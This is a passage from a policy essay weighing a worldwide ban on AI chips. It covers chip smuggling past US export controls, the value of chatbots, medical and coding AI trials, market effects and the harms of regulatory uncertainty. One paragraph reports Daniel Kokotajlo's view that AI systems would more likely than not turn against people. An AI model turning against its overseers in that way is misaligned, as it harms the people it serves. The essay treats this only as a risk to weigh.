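American export controls, which began in October 2022, are the closest thing to a real test of a chip ban, but they had large gaps. Nvidia designed the H800, a slightly modified H100, to comply with the first rules, and Chinese companies could buy it for nearly seven months before the US government stopped sales, according to IFP's *The H20 Problem*. They could buy a weaker chip, the H20, until April 2025. Huawei used shell companies to get more than two million advanced dies (the bare silicon at the centre of a chip) from TSMC.

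Smuggling supplied many more chips. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. C4ADS (2026), which investigates illicit trade, used customs records to trace 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. These amounts are small compared with the two largest cases in Epoch AI's list of smuggling allegations, which make up almost 90 per cent of the computing power allegedly diverted. American prosecutors have charged people in one of those cases, and the allegations in the other come from press reports.

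Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. The central estimate assumes that investigators find about a quarter of it, a figure taken partly from research on tax evasion. China's own factories add to the supply, and Huawei's reported shipments almost doubled in the year to mid-2026.

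Even with smuggled chips, China had less than a tenth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Export controls probably contributed to this, although American companies were also spending much more. DeepSeek's chief executive has said his company's problem was the ban on chips, never money.

Chinese models were nevertheless fairly close behind American ones, trailing by an average of about seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025 on Epoch's index of model capabilities. Sanderson and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3 performed at least as well as the largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta had released five months earlier, and that DeepSeek reported using about a tenth as many GPU hours, on inferior chips. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, and its count of GPU hours covers only the final training run, not earlier experiments.

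A worldwide ban might delay AI by more than seven months. Chinese developers were able to buy weaker chips legally, rent better ones abroad and smuggle others out of a growing world supply. They could also study the research and models of American companies that had all the chips they could afford. Under a worldwide ban, no developer would be far ahead for others to copy, and smugglers would have no new chips to divert.

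A worldwide ban would in some respects be harder to maintain than the US export controls. The United States imposed those controls on a rival while its own companies kept making and buying chips. A ban would require it to stop those companies too, and China would have to close the factories it built in response to the controls. The record since 2022 shows that many restricted chips still reach China when they can be sold legally elsewhere, but it doesn't show whether both governments would enforce a ban on themselves.

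### Delaying the danger and preventing it

If better algorithms, secret projects or a broken treaty eventually bring the danger back, the ban will only have delayed it. The average person has about 40 years left to live, so postponing a catastrophe by ten years would give that person up to ten more years of life. For people alive today, this delay would be worth almost as much as removing a quarter of the danger, even if the catastrophe is just as likely when the ban ends. It would do almost nothing for later generations, who would never be born whether the catastrophe came sooner or later.

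A chip ban would prevent a catastrophe only if people used the delay to make AI safer. Above all, researchers would need to solve the alignment problem, which means making AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. They would also need a way to check that they had succeeded. Governments would have to agree on who does the checking and what result would justify lifting the ban. Otherwise, the ban might end for political reasons before anyone was ready.

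A chip ban could hinder AI safety research, which relies largely on experiments on models. Plan A would use AI as capable as the best human experts to do much of this research inside guarded data centres. In the AI Futures Project's discussion, one participant objects that a delay is worth much less if nobody has capable AI to help. The MIRI draft would at least let researchers keep running existing models, but Krueger's proposal would take away the hardware they need for experiments.

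The commenter who wanted to dismantle the supply chain expects a long ban to help even without much technical progress. France and Germany were enemies a century ago and are now close allies, and he thinks a similar change between the United States and China would make superintelligence much safer to attempt. Alexander is less willing to wait that long because nuclear war and engineered pandemics could kill people in the meantime. He suggests a delay of decades at most, and Plan A aims to finish the work by about 2040.

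## What people would lose if AI chips were banned

A ban would allow extra years for safety research, but people would have less AI, or worse AI, while it lasted. Some would lose services they use every day, and others would pay more for them as chips wore out and demand grew. Everyone would miss the benefits of later models, which might be very large or very small. Researchers have begun to measure what today's AI is worth to people, but any figure for future AI is a forecast.

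### How a ban would reach users

A limit on training would leave finished models running. It might make them cheaper to use, because developers could serve customers with the chips they had used for large training runs. Customers would lose only the improvements that later models would have brought.

If chip production stopped, providers would have to rely on their existing chips, which would gradually fail. Under the earlier assumptions that a fifth of the chips fail each year and software becomes 1.5 times as efficient, providers could handle 20 per cent more requests each year. If demand doubled every year, customers would want eight times as much after three years, but providers could supply only 1.7 times as much, so they would have to raise prices or turn people away. If software instead became three times as efficient each year, they could supply almost 14 times as much, and prices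 might fall. A production halt therefore wouldn't necessarily make AI more expensive, but providers could no longer relieve a shortage by buying more chips.

If governments also removed existing chips, as Krueger proposes, most AI services would stop immediately. People could still run small open-weight models on ordinary laptops, but the results would be much worse.

### The value of chatbots to their users

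Most people pay little or nothing for chatbots, so sales are a poor measure of what they would lose. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked about 1,500 American users in July 2025 and 1,900 in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, chosen at random for each person. The researchers used the share who accepted each amount to estimate how much compensation users would need.

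The average rose from $98 a month to $124.50. With 115 million adult users, that makes AI chatbots worth about $172 billion a year to Americans, on top of what they pay for them. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the figure for July 2026 at $183 billion. All the growth since March came from new users, while the average value per user fell slightly.

The median is far lower. In March 2026 half of users would have given up AI for a month for about $11, while 12 per cent refused even $500. Regular users valued it much more than occasional users did, and people who used it for work also valued it more. A ban that removed chatbots would be a small nuisance to most users and a serious loss to a minority. Three-quarters of users had no paid subscription, and a provider short of chips would probably cut free access first.

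These are answers to a hypothetical question, and people may behave differently when offered real money. The researchers counted no valuation above $500, which lowers the average, and respondents may have forgotten the AI inside other products, such as search engines. But each person also imagined going a month without AI while everyone else kept it. A student might want a large sum to give up a chatbot that classmates still use, and much less if they all lost it.

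The average value is almost $1,500 a year. At Jones's figure of $250,000 for a year of life, that is worth about two days of life for each year without AI, or three weeks over a ten-year ban. The median user would lose the equivalent of about two days of life over ten years without chatbots. Both ten-year losses are below the five weeks assumed for the "cheap ban" in the break-even examples, but they leave out medicine, income and everything future models might do.

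### What AI has done for patients

Doctors have tested AI in several randomised trials, with very uneven results.

| Trial | What the researchers measured | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening, Sweden, about 106,000 women | Share of cancers that screening found | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Colonoscopy, 685 patients | Patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer | 40.4% | 54.8% |
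| Doctors diagnosing written cases, with or without GPT-4 | Average score | 74% | 76% (not a significant difference) |
| Primary care, Kenya, about 9,300 patients analysed | Treatment failed within 14 days | 2.0% | 2.2% (not a significant difference) |

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) describes the breast-screening trial, in which AI marked suspicious areas on each scan and decided whether one or two radiologists should read it. False alarms were no more common than under the standard method, in which two radiologists read every scan. Sánchez (2026), reviewing the evidence on AI and diagnosis in *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent, but that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer. Finding more cancers should save lives, but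 some of the extra cancers found might never have harmed anyone.

AI has helped less when doctors have to put together a patient's whole story. In the trial with written cases, GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, so the doctors had access to better answers than they gave. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) found that clinical officers in Kenya, who have three years of training, wrote better notes and treatment plans with AI, but their patients recovered about as often as other patients. The odds of failure were lower with AI after adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, but that could easily have been chance.

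Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, found much the same at two Nigerian clinics. Health workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of patients after getting AI advice. Academics who later read the notes preferred the revised plans, but doctors who had examined the same patients saw little or no improvement. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, another randomised study, members of the public who used chatbots were no better than a control group at identifying a likely illness or deciding what to do about it.

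A chip ban would least threaten the benefits with the best evidence. Software that reads breast scans is far smaller than a leading language model, and the Swedish trial began in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A hospital could probably run such software on ordinary computers. A ban would more seriously threaten systems like the Kenyan one, which relies on a large language model in an outside data centre.

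Taking AI away may also leave some patients worse off than if their doctors had never used it. Sánchez describes one study of doctors who began using AI routinely. They then found adenomas in 22.4 per cent of the colonoscopies they did without it, down from 28.4 per cent before. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something else may explain the drop. If the effect is real, a government that removes medical AI should give doctors time to practise without it.

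The difference between small and large models also matters in science. Developers of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Training it took roughly 3 × 10^21 operations, judging by the hardware its developers described, which is below even the MIRI draft's limit for unsupervised runs. Training limits would allow specialised systems like this one but restrict the general models that now help researchers write code and check proofs.

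### More code but little more software

Programmers have adopted AI faster than most professions, and their work leaves detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every kind of tool, including agents that work on their own, saved changes to their code 180 per cent more often. They worked on 50 per cent more projects but released only 30 per cent more finished versions of their software.

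Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app stores. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps had not. Either the extra apps are poor or users haven't found them yet, and the data don't show which. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use.

Later figures show even more activity. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counts 16.46 million sets of changes credited to AI on GitHub in September 2026, almost 20 times as many as a year earlier. It does not establish how much additional usable software resulted. In an earlier randomised trial by Becker and colleagues (2025), which Demirer and colleagues cite, AI tools made experienced developers 19 per cent slower.

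Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to weak links in the process. AI writes code quickly, but people still have to review it, combine it with other work and decide what to release, and they have not become faster at those tasks. If a ban removed the tools, the loss would be closer to the 30 per cent than to the 180.

Economists disagree about whether gains like these have reached the whole economy. In March 2026, Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a review he updates as evidence arrives, that revised American data had begun to show them. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) reports that the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu found it hard in 2024 to see very large gains from current AI, while Brynjolfsson expects massive ones. The evidence so far supports a moderate benefit from existing AI, large in some jobs and close to zero in others.

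### Forecasts of cures and rapid growth

Some people forecast much larger benefits. Bostrom's case for superintelligence, for example, depends on medicine that would prevent most deaths. Such cures are speculative in all the same ways as extinction. AI might propose a drug in a day, but patients would still have to take it for months or years before anyone knew whether it was safe. Whether people ignore speculative outcomes or take small chances of them seriously, they should apply the same standard to extinction and to much longer lives.

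The best-known argument about growth comes from Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, which aims to automate work. Supporters of a pause often say they favor technology in general and make an exception for AI. Barnett thinks this claim will become less credible as AI accounts for more of the economy. In simple economic models, AI that could replace human workers would make growth ten or more times faster. Nearly all improvement in living standards would then come from AI, so stopping AI would stop most progress. He compares a pause today to a pause on electricity in 1880, which would have held back most of the inventions that came later.

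Barnett's argument is much stronger against a permanent ban than against a short one. If AI raised income growth from 2 to 20 per cent a year, people would be 6.2 times as rich after ten years as they are now. If a ban delayed that change by two years, they would be 4.5 times as rich, and if the ban were permanent, only 1.2 times. If extra consumption loses its value as fast as in Jones's middle case (*γ* = 2), the loss in the tenth year would hurt people about as much as a 6 per cent pay cut today under the two-year ban, and a 40 per cent cut under the permanent one.

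One reader replied to Barnett that growth would pass 5 per cent a year even if AI stopped improving in 2027, because companies would still be adapting existing models to robots. The same reader expected robots to do at least a tenth of today's manual work by 2030 despite a pause. Another reader doubted that robots would do that much by then, with or without a pause. Robots learn partly in computer simulations, which need a lot of compute, so a limit on AI chips would slow robotics too, though less than it would slow language models. The first reader's forecasts therefore fit a limit on training better than a halt in chip production.

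Evidence from programming also counts against Barnett's argument. Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI's output is a poor substitute for human effort at the next stage of production, so even unlimited AI-written code would add only a limited amount of finished software. The same could be true in law offices, factories and laboratories. Barnett's models avoid this limit by assuming that AI can replace people at every stage, which no existing AI can do. If such AI is developed, his argument will be much stronger.

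The comparison with electricity is also open to dispute. At a Harvard conference that Fortune (2024) covered, the law professor Noah Feldman said electricity was probably "the most regulated industry in U.S. history" and that companies still innovated in it. This is a good answer to people who think any regulation stops progress, but it gives little support to a chip ban, because governments regulated electricity without outlawing generators.

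Growth figures can also overstate how much better off people would be. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) estimates that without stronger climate policy, the warming AI causes would cancel about a fifth of AI's economic gains if AI raises growth modestly, or about a quarter if it starts a new industrial revolution. Most of the gains would still remain, and governments could reduce the damage by cutting emissions.

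### McCluskey's model of a pause

Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, published a model in May 2026 of what a pause would do to share prices. He wanted to protect his own investments and to judge how strongly people would oppose a pause. His main assumptions are that:

- an international agency restricts the most powerful data centres for two years from the start of 2028, which slows AI progress to a fifth of its normal pace;
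- spending on training falls by 90 per cent, though cheaper compute leads people to use existing models more;
- after the pause, regulators allow AI to improve at half the pace it would have without rules;
- without a pause, economic growth would rise to 30 per cent a year by 2040;
- share prices before the pause are not a bubble.

McCluskey says the growth figure reflects what he thinks investors will believe in 2028 more than it reflects his own forecast. On these assumptions, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 27.8 per cent at once. A year later it has recovered about a third of the loss.

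| Part of the index, as McCluskey divides it | Immediate fall | Fall after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | 68.9% | 63.9% |
| Chipmakers | 56.2% | 49.5% |
| Companies that sell AI applications | 43.6% | 34.1% |
| Large cloud companies | 34.1% | 23.8% |
| Companies outside AI | 12.0% | 0.6% |
| Whole index | 27.8% | 17.6% |

In the model, companies outside AI recover almost completely because most of their fall is brief panic. Lower interest rates also help. They are about 7 per cent in 2029, compared with the 11 per cent McCluskey expects without a pause.

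When he varied his assumptions about how important AI is to economic growth and how much of its value depends on training new models, the immediate fall ranged from 18.9 to 35.9 per cent. Lengthening the pause from one year to four only increased the fall from 27.5 to 29.6 per cent, presumably because investors expect slower progress long after the pause ends.

The range is probably too narrow. McCluskey calls some of his assumptions fairly arbitrary, and he did not test the one about a bubble. In his main case, AI revenue without a pause reaches $200 trillion in 2040, more than the whole world economy produces today. The program calculates that AI companies would lose $840 trillion in market value, more than ten times his assumed value for the entire index. The final percentages must therefore depend heavily on how he scaled that loss down.

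His pause is also milder than a chip ban, because companies in his model keep buying chips to run existing AI. A production halt would end those sales, so chipmakers would probably lose more than 56 per cent. However, Storm (2026) argues that AI shares are already a bubble, because the technology will raise productivity too little to justify the spending. If he is right, shares would fall without a ban, and a ban could only make them fall sooner.

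Rapid progress could hurt investors too. The Online Citizen's *Citrini Research warns of 2028 economic collapse driven by artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a thought experiment, not a forecast, in which companies replace so many office workers that consumers stop spending. In it, shares have fallen by 38 per cent and unemployment has reached 10.2 per cent by 2028. That crash would be worse than any in McCluskey's published results.

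### Why share prices are a poor measure of wellbeing

A share price reflects the profits investors expect a company to make and leaves out most of what its customers gain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that chatbots are worth $172 billion a year to American consumers, while consumers worldwide paid the four main providers about $14 billion in 2025. A law that made AI free to use could make those companies' shares worthless and still leave their customers better off, at least for a while.

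Share prices can also rise because somebody else loses. If a company replaces a worker with AI and keeps the wages as profit, its shares go up, but much of that gain comes from the worker's lost wages. A pause that prevents this lowers share prices by more than it lowers people's combined income. Investors also probably haven't lowered share prices to account for the risk of extinction, since no investment would pay off afterwards.

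Falling share prices affect people who own no shares, mainly because shareholders spend less. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute uses a standard estimate that each dollar of lost share wealth reduces spending by about two cents. At that rate, McCluskey's immediate loss of $20 trillion would reduce American spending by $400 billion a year, or about 1.3 per cent of current GDP. After share prices partly recovered, the reduction would be about 0.8 per cent. That would be painful and could contribute to a recession, but it is far less than a 28 per cent fall in living standards.

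A ban would also reduce investment. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that AI supports American growth through heavy capital spending and the wealth it creates for shareholders. Construction workers and equipment suppliers would lose work as soon as companies stopped building data centres, while any safety benefit might take years to appear.

### Who would lose and who might gain

Shareholders and employees of AI companies would bear the most visible losses, and many ordinary savers own the same shares through pension funds. Halting production would hurt Taiwan and South Korea more than most countries, because TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung supply so much of the hardware. Among users, people who depend on AI every day would lose the most.

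Some people would gain from a ban. If factories stayed open but made fewer AI chips and less of the memory that goes with them, they might have more capacity for phones and consoles. Fewer new data centres would also mean less demand for electricity.

Workers whose jobs AI threatens have a stronger reason to favour a ban. About a fifth of the AI users whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed in 2026 thought it at least somewhat likely that automation would affect their own jobs. How much a ban would protect them depends on its form. A training limit would stop AI from learning to do more jobs, but it could make existing models cheaper and so speed up the replacement of workers whose jobs those models can already do. A production halt would protect these workers better if it made AI scarce. Neither would help a programmer who lost her job in a recession the ban caused. Unemployment benefits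 or retraining would protect workers without taking AI away from patients.

People in poorer countries own few AI shares, so a market crash would directly cost them less. They may have more to lose from missing out on future AI. Agweyu and colleagues report that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors for every 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In low- and middle-income countries, 60 per cent of deaths from treatable conditions are among people who had already reached a clinic or hospital, which suggests that better advice to health workers could save many lives.

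The AI in the Kenyan trial cost about four cents per patient. Even if a chip shortage raised that tenfold, to 40 cents, a doctor's advice would still cost the clinic more. The greater danger for the clinic is that a provider short of chips would drop it in favour of customers in rich countries. The present system did not measurably improve patients' recovery, so a training limit that left it running would preserve something of uncertain value and might prevent the clinic from ever getting one that works.

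## The cost of living under the threat of regulation

A ban on AI chips would cause material losses once it took effect, but expecting a ban could affect people sooner. A student might avoid a career in AI, a laboratory might put off buying chips, and a hobbyist might worry. These are effects of regulatory threat, the prospect that governments will restrict something lawful today, before anyone knows whether, when or how they will.

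Nobody seems to have published a full argument against chip bans on these grounds. thedavidsj comes close when he writes that governments couldn't control AI chips as tightly as some campaigners want without intruding on everyone's privacy and freedom, but he is describing the controls themselves. A reconstruction of the argument might run as follows:

1. People make plans that last for years, and they do better when they can rely on what the law will allow.
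2. Serious proposals to ban or limit AI chips make people unsure whether they will be able to buy, keep or work with powerful computers.
3. This uncertainty worries some people, leads others to change their plans, and leaves them all dependent on decisions that officials have yet to make.
4. These are real harms even if no ban ever follows.
5. A government considering a ban should therefore count them as part of its cost.

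Anyone who has turned down a job because of a law that never passed will find the fourth step easy to accept. The second step is weaker, because people can't worry about a proposal they haven't heard of, and most have probably never heard of Plan A or the MIRI draft.

According to the fifth step, a ban harms people by leaving them uncertain about regulation, but passing the ban would partly end that uncertainty. People know what they may own once a clear law is in force, but they have to keep guessing if a government discusses a ban for ten years and never passes one. The argument is therefore stronger against vague or endlessly postponed restrictions than against a well-defined ban.

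### Plan A and home computers

Plan A contains a good example of a vague restriction. Scott Alexander explains in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the plan mainly regulates specialised chips such as the H100, which he prices at $40,000. Training one frontier model without such chips would require linking 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world, according to the plan's estimate. Nobody could do that secretly today, but a developer might be able to if people owned far more consumer hardware.

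The plan therefore includes a contingency in case the production of consumer hardware seems to be heading for about twice today's level. Governments might then cap production and let manufacturers trade permits for shares of the total. They might also have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that nobody could use them to train AI. If governments did both, the cap would apply only to chips of the old design.

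Alexander says nobody would take away laptops or phones that people already own. Buyers wouldn't need a licence, though they might pay a tax on new devices until manufacturers had redesigned the chips. He says governments might be able to skip this step if AI doesn't cause explosive economic growth.

His own figures make that last assurance doubtful. He estimates that production would double by the mid-2030s even at its present growth rate, which implies about 8 per cent a year. If demand kept growing at that rate and a cap held production at twice today's level from 2035, buyers in 2040 would get about a third less computing power than they wanted. The gamer with a PlayStation 5 would keep it but might pay more for the next console.

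Alexander also doesn't say who would decide when production "seemed" to be heading for the limit, how high the tax might go, or whether the limit would count devices or their total computing power. No government has adopted any of this, though. The AI Futures Project calls Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction, and the contingency is a possible amendment to it, years away.

Some of Alexander's readers objected most to the redesign. One pointed out that graphics and AI both depend on multiplying large tables of numbers, so a chip that couldn't do the arithmetic for AI would be little use for games. Nvidia tried something similar in 2021 by selling graphics cards that detected cryptocurrency mining and ran it at about half speed. The company soon accidentally released software that removed the limit, and programmers later found ways around it.

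A redesign that weakened the connections between chips would be harder to defeat and would bother fewer people. Large training runs need those connections, but games don't, and Nvidia has already dropped its fast chip-to-chip links from gaming cards. The kind of redesign governments chose would mostly determine whether the contingency felt like a minor technical standard or a lock on people's own computers.

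### Worry

One reader of Alexander's essay had built a home computer from cheap, old server parts in 2016. This reader feared that today's data-centre chips would never become affordable second-hand ones, but wasn't afraid of losing a laptop. Another reader, whose husband already couldn't buy a new computer, thought the plan would prevent him from ever getting a useful one.

Others thought the fears were exaggerated. One reader looked into renting out a gaming card for AI training and found it would earn only a few dollars a month, which suggests that such cards aren't worth restricting. On a related forum, another counted about 250 posts about whether people could still build gaming computers, and complained that hardly anyone there had noticed the plan's main rules don't restrict graphics cards. People who comment on an essay about chip regulation care unusually strongly about computers,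 so these remarks show what the worry is about but not how common it is.

Nobody has measured how the threat of a chip ban affects people's happiness. The nearest good evidence concerns people who fear losing their jobs. Francis Green's *Unpacking the Misery Multiplier* (2011), which used an annual survey of the same Australians, found that extreme job insecurity lowered life satisfaction by about as much as unemployment did. Studies in rich countries typically find that unemployment lowers life satisfaction by roughly half a point on a scale from 0 to 10, and sometimes more. Green also found that good prospects of finding another job greatly reduced the harm from insecurity. For men, being certain of finding an equally good job removed more than half of it.

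Simon Luechinger, Stephan Meier and Alois Stutzer reached a similar conclusion in *Why Does Unemployment Hurt the Employed?* (2010), using data from Germany, the United States and the European Union. When unemployment rose, private-sector workers who still had jobs became less satisfied with their lives. Public employees, who are harder to dismiss, were much less affected. Both groups live through the same recession, so the difference suggests that fear of losing a job causes part of the drop in satisfaction.

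These findings apply fairly directly to people whose jobs depend on AI chips, such as Nvidia engineers or data centre staff, but poorly to hobbyists. A job provides income, status and companionship, and a person who loses one may also lose their home. Someone who fears paying more for a graphics card in 2035 has much less at stake, so half a point would be far too high an estimate for most owners of home computers.

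### Plans that people put off

The second harm is better documented, at least for companies. Davis (2015), in *Politics vs. the Economy*, explains that uncertainty about policy can delay investment and hiring when they are costly to reverse. Waiting to build a factory, for example, lets a company avoid what could be an expensive mistake.

The university laboratory's 64 H100s cost about $1.9 million, at $30,000 each. Suppose the laboratory expects to use them for five years but sees a one-in-four chance that the government will confiscate them after one year without compensation. On average, it can then expect only four years of use, so the purchase loses a fifth of its expected value before any law passes. A promise to pay a fair price for confiscated chips would remove most of the reason to delay buying, and would cost the government nothing if it never banned them.

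To measure such effects across whole economies, *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (Baker, Bloom and Davis, 2016) presents an index based on how many newspaper articles mention the economy, uncertainty and policy together. People read 12,000 articles to check that the count reflected uncertainty about economic policy. The American index rose sharply around close presidential elections, the 9/11 attacks and the 2011 dispute over the federal debt ceiling.

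In the United States, a rise in the policy uncertainty index as large as the one between 2005–2006 and 2011–2012 was followed by falls of about 6 per cent in investment, 1.1 per cent in industrial production and 0.35 per cent in employment. Baker and colleagues also found declines in a group of 12 major economies. But uncertainty often rises because the economy is already in trouble, so some of these declines might have happened anyway.

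They also compared companies by how much they sold to the government. A shorter account of the research, also called *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, reports that those that sold more cut investment and hiring more when policy became uncertain. This remained true after the researchers accounted for general nervousness in the stock market, which makes it more likely that policy uncertainty itself was responsible.

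Chipmakers and data-centre companies are at least as exposed to a chip ban as defence contractors are to a budget dispute, so the effect probably runs in the same direction for them. The estimated size of the effect doesn't transfer, because the index measures uncertainty about all economic policy during a period that included a financial crisis, and a proposed chip ban is only one issue. The study also provides little evidence about students choosing careers.

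American trade with China offers a closer parallel, because the feared policy never took effect. From 1980, the president had to renew China's normal tariff status every year, and Congress could then overturn the decision. VoxChina's *Taking Stock of Trade Policy Uncertainty* reports that after 1989 Congress began to consider revoking the status, a change that would have raised tariffs by an average of 30 percentage points. The House of Representatives passed bills to revoke it in 1991 and 1992, but the president vetoed them and China kept its status.

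The threat still affected trade. In *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare*, Handley and Limão (2017) estimate that its removal after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 can account for more than a third of the growth in Chinese exports to the United States between 2000 and 2005. Exporters had been reluctant to spend money on entering a market that Congress might close. American consumers gained as much from the end of the uncertainty as they would have from a permanent tariff cut of 13 percentage points.

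That strongly supports the claim that a threat can do harm without being carried out, though the estimate depends on an economic model and concerns companies entering a foreign market. The estimate also leaves out the American factory workers whom the uncertainty had been protecting from competition. In *The Surprisingly Swift Decline of US Manufacturing Employment* (2016), Justin Pierce and Peter Schott linked the end of the same threat to large job losses in American factories. A threat to ban AI chips might similarly protect some workers by making employers hesitate before they build a business around AI.

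### Depending on officials' discretion

People can also lose something even when they neither worry nor change their plans. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master is unfree even if he may do as he likes all day, because the master could interfere at any time without having to answer for it. Pettit calls this domination and defines freedom as its absence.

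On this view, an official who could forbid a laboratory's chips at will has power over the laboratory even if he never uses it. The researchers have to stay on good terms with him and guess what he wants. Pettit doesn't object to laws as such, because he thinks interference dominates no one if it follows known rules and citizens can contest and control it. A power to restrict "dangerous" hardware, with no definition and no appeal, would put private owners at someone's mercy, whereas a statute that limits them to eight H100s would take away an option without doing so.

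Something like this already happens to AI developers. Alexander recounts that the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable model in 2026 because it was concerned that people might use it for hacking and terrorism, and lifted the ban after the company promised extra safeguards. He describes an informal arrangement in which companies now "voluntarily" hold back powerful models until they can satisfy the government. Companies can't be sure what will satisfy the government, and their customers know even less.

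Plan A would replace only some of this uncertainty with rules. In a reply to the critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a Plan A co-author says that, beyond the plan's main requirements, nations would have to "handle things on a case by case basis". The co-author was discussing relations between governments and thought the plan would still improve on the present situation. But companies and hobbyists affected by those decisions would also have to wait to find out what they were.

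Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two critics of Pettit, argue that an unused power reduces people's freedom only to the extent that someone is likely to use it. If they are right, Plan A's contingency reduces people's freedom very little today, because several unlikely things would have to happen first. Pettit's account gives the contingency more weight, but the account also applies to private power. A hospital that relies on a company's AI model depends on the company's goodwill if the company can withdraw the model whenever it likes. An uncontrollable superintelligence would be a far worse master than any regulator.

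### The threat from AI itself

Supporters of a ban can accept the whole argument and reply that people already live under the threat of AI. Surveys suggest that this worry is far more common than any worry about graphics cards. In a Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 American adults in June 2025, 50 per cent said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Only 10 per cent were more excited than concerned.

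In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in August 2025, 71 per cent of Americans said they were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. A YouGov poll that summer found 43 per cent at least somewhat concerned that it might end the human race. Both polls predate the Hugging Face intrusion and the other incidents of 2026, which are unlikely to have eased these concerns.

For some people the fear is intense. Rodriguez and Cox summarise an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project. He thinks that under current conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn against people, and he doesn't expect researchers to solve the problem in time. Someone who believes this has much more reason to worry than someone who fears a tax on laptops.

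It is less clear that a ban would relieve the fear. People who tell pollsters that AI concerns them may rarely think about it otherwise. A ban would reassure people only if they believed it was working, and seeing governments dismantle an industry might convince others that the danger was worse than they had thought. A limit on training would also do little for workers who fear that existing models will replace them.

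Alexander also replies that nobody expects governments to adopt Plan A soon. In the plan's own scenario, they do so only in 2028 or 2029, when the danger has become obvious. Until then, he wants supporters to spread the idea and governments to take low-risk, reversible steps. Waiting postpones the material losses but not the uncertainty, because people have to guess what governments will do until they decide. Once adopted, the plan would also let a pause continue indefinitely if researchers hadn't made AI safe.

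### An example in wellbeing-years

Economists can compare harms like these in wellbeing-years. One wellbeing-year is a change of one point in one person's life satisfaction, on a 0-to-10 scale, for one year. The British Treasury has recommended this unit for judging public policies since 2021. The inputs in this table are invented.

| Invented case | People | Change in life satisfaction | Years | Total, in wellbeing-years |
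|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip users worry about a ban | 5 million | −0.1 | 3 | −1.5 million |
| The same worry lasts until 2040 | 5 million | −0.1 | 14 | −7 million |
| A ban makes the public less afraid of AI | 500 million | +0.02 | 3 | +30 million |
| A ban makes the public slightly more afraid | 500 million | −0.002 | 3 | −3 million |
| Owners of ordinary computers worry a little | 1 billion | −0.01 | 3 | −30 million |

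If only chip users worry and the public is relieved, the total relief is 20 times as large as the total worry. Even relief of 0.001 points per person would cancel the worry. But the result depends almost entirely on how many people each effect reaches. If the threat spread from a few million chip users to a billion owners of ordinary computers, a loss of just 0.01 points each would cancel the relief.

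Surveys are unlikely to settle which of these cases is closest to the truth. A person's life satisfaction typically differs from the average by about two points, so researchers would need two groups of about 157,000 people each to reliably detect a difference of 0.02 points. Even the direction of the public's reaction could remain unknown, and whether the total is positive or negative depends on it.

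The totals are small next to the losses in the break-even examples. Economists who use the measure commonly count a year of healthy life as six or seven wellbeing-years. At six, the chip users' 1.5 million wellbeing-years equal 250,000 years of life, or about 16 minutes for each person in the world. In the "cheap ban" example, the assumed loss was five weeks per person. Adding 16 minutes to *C* would raise that example's break-even probability by only about 0.0003 percentage points, and subtracting the public's relief, about five and a half hours each, would hardly lower it.

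The example leaves out delayed investment, which could matter more because it might slow medical progress or income growth for people who have never heard of the threat. It also leaves out domination, which Pettit considers a harm whether or not it makes anyone unhappy.

### Clear limits and exemptions

A government could avoid much of the harm by specifying which hardware it will not restrict. One of Alexander's readers would accept restrictions on any hardware too powerful to run from a normal household socket. An American socket can safely supply about 1.4 kilowatts for long periods, roughly what one H100 needs with its supporting equipment. The limit of eight H100s that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest would therefore easily satisfy this reader today. If legislators wrote such an exemption into law, a billion owners of phones, laptops and consoles would have little reason to worry.

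A law could also shorten the remaining uncertainty and make it less burdensome. For Plan A's contingency, it could define how to measure production, name the body that measures it, and give manufacturers several years' notice before a cap begins. It could guarantee that people may keep the devices they have bought, or set the price at which the government would buy them back. It could also give owners a right to appeal, which would address much of Pettit's concern about discretion. But with long notice, people who want chips will rush to buy them before the cap begins.

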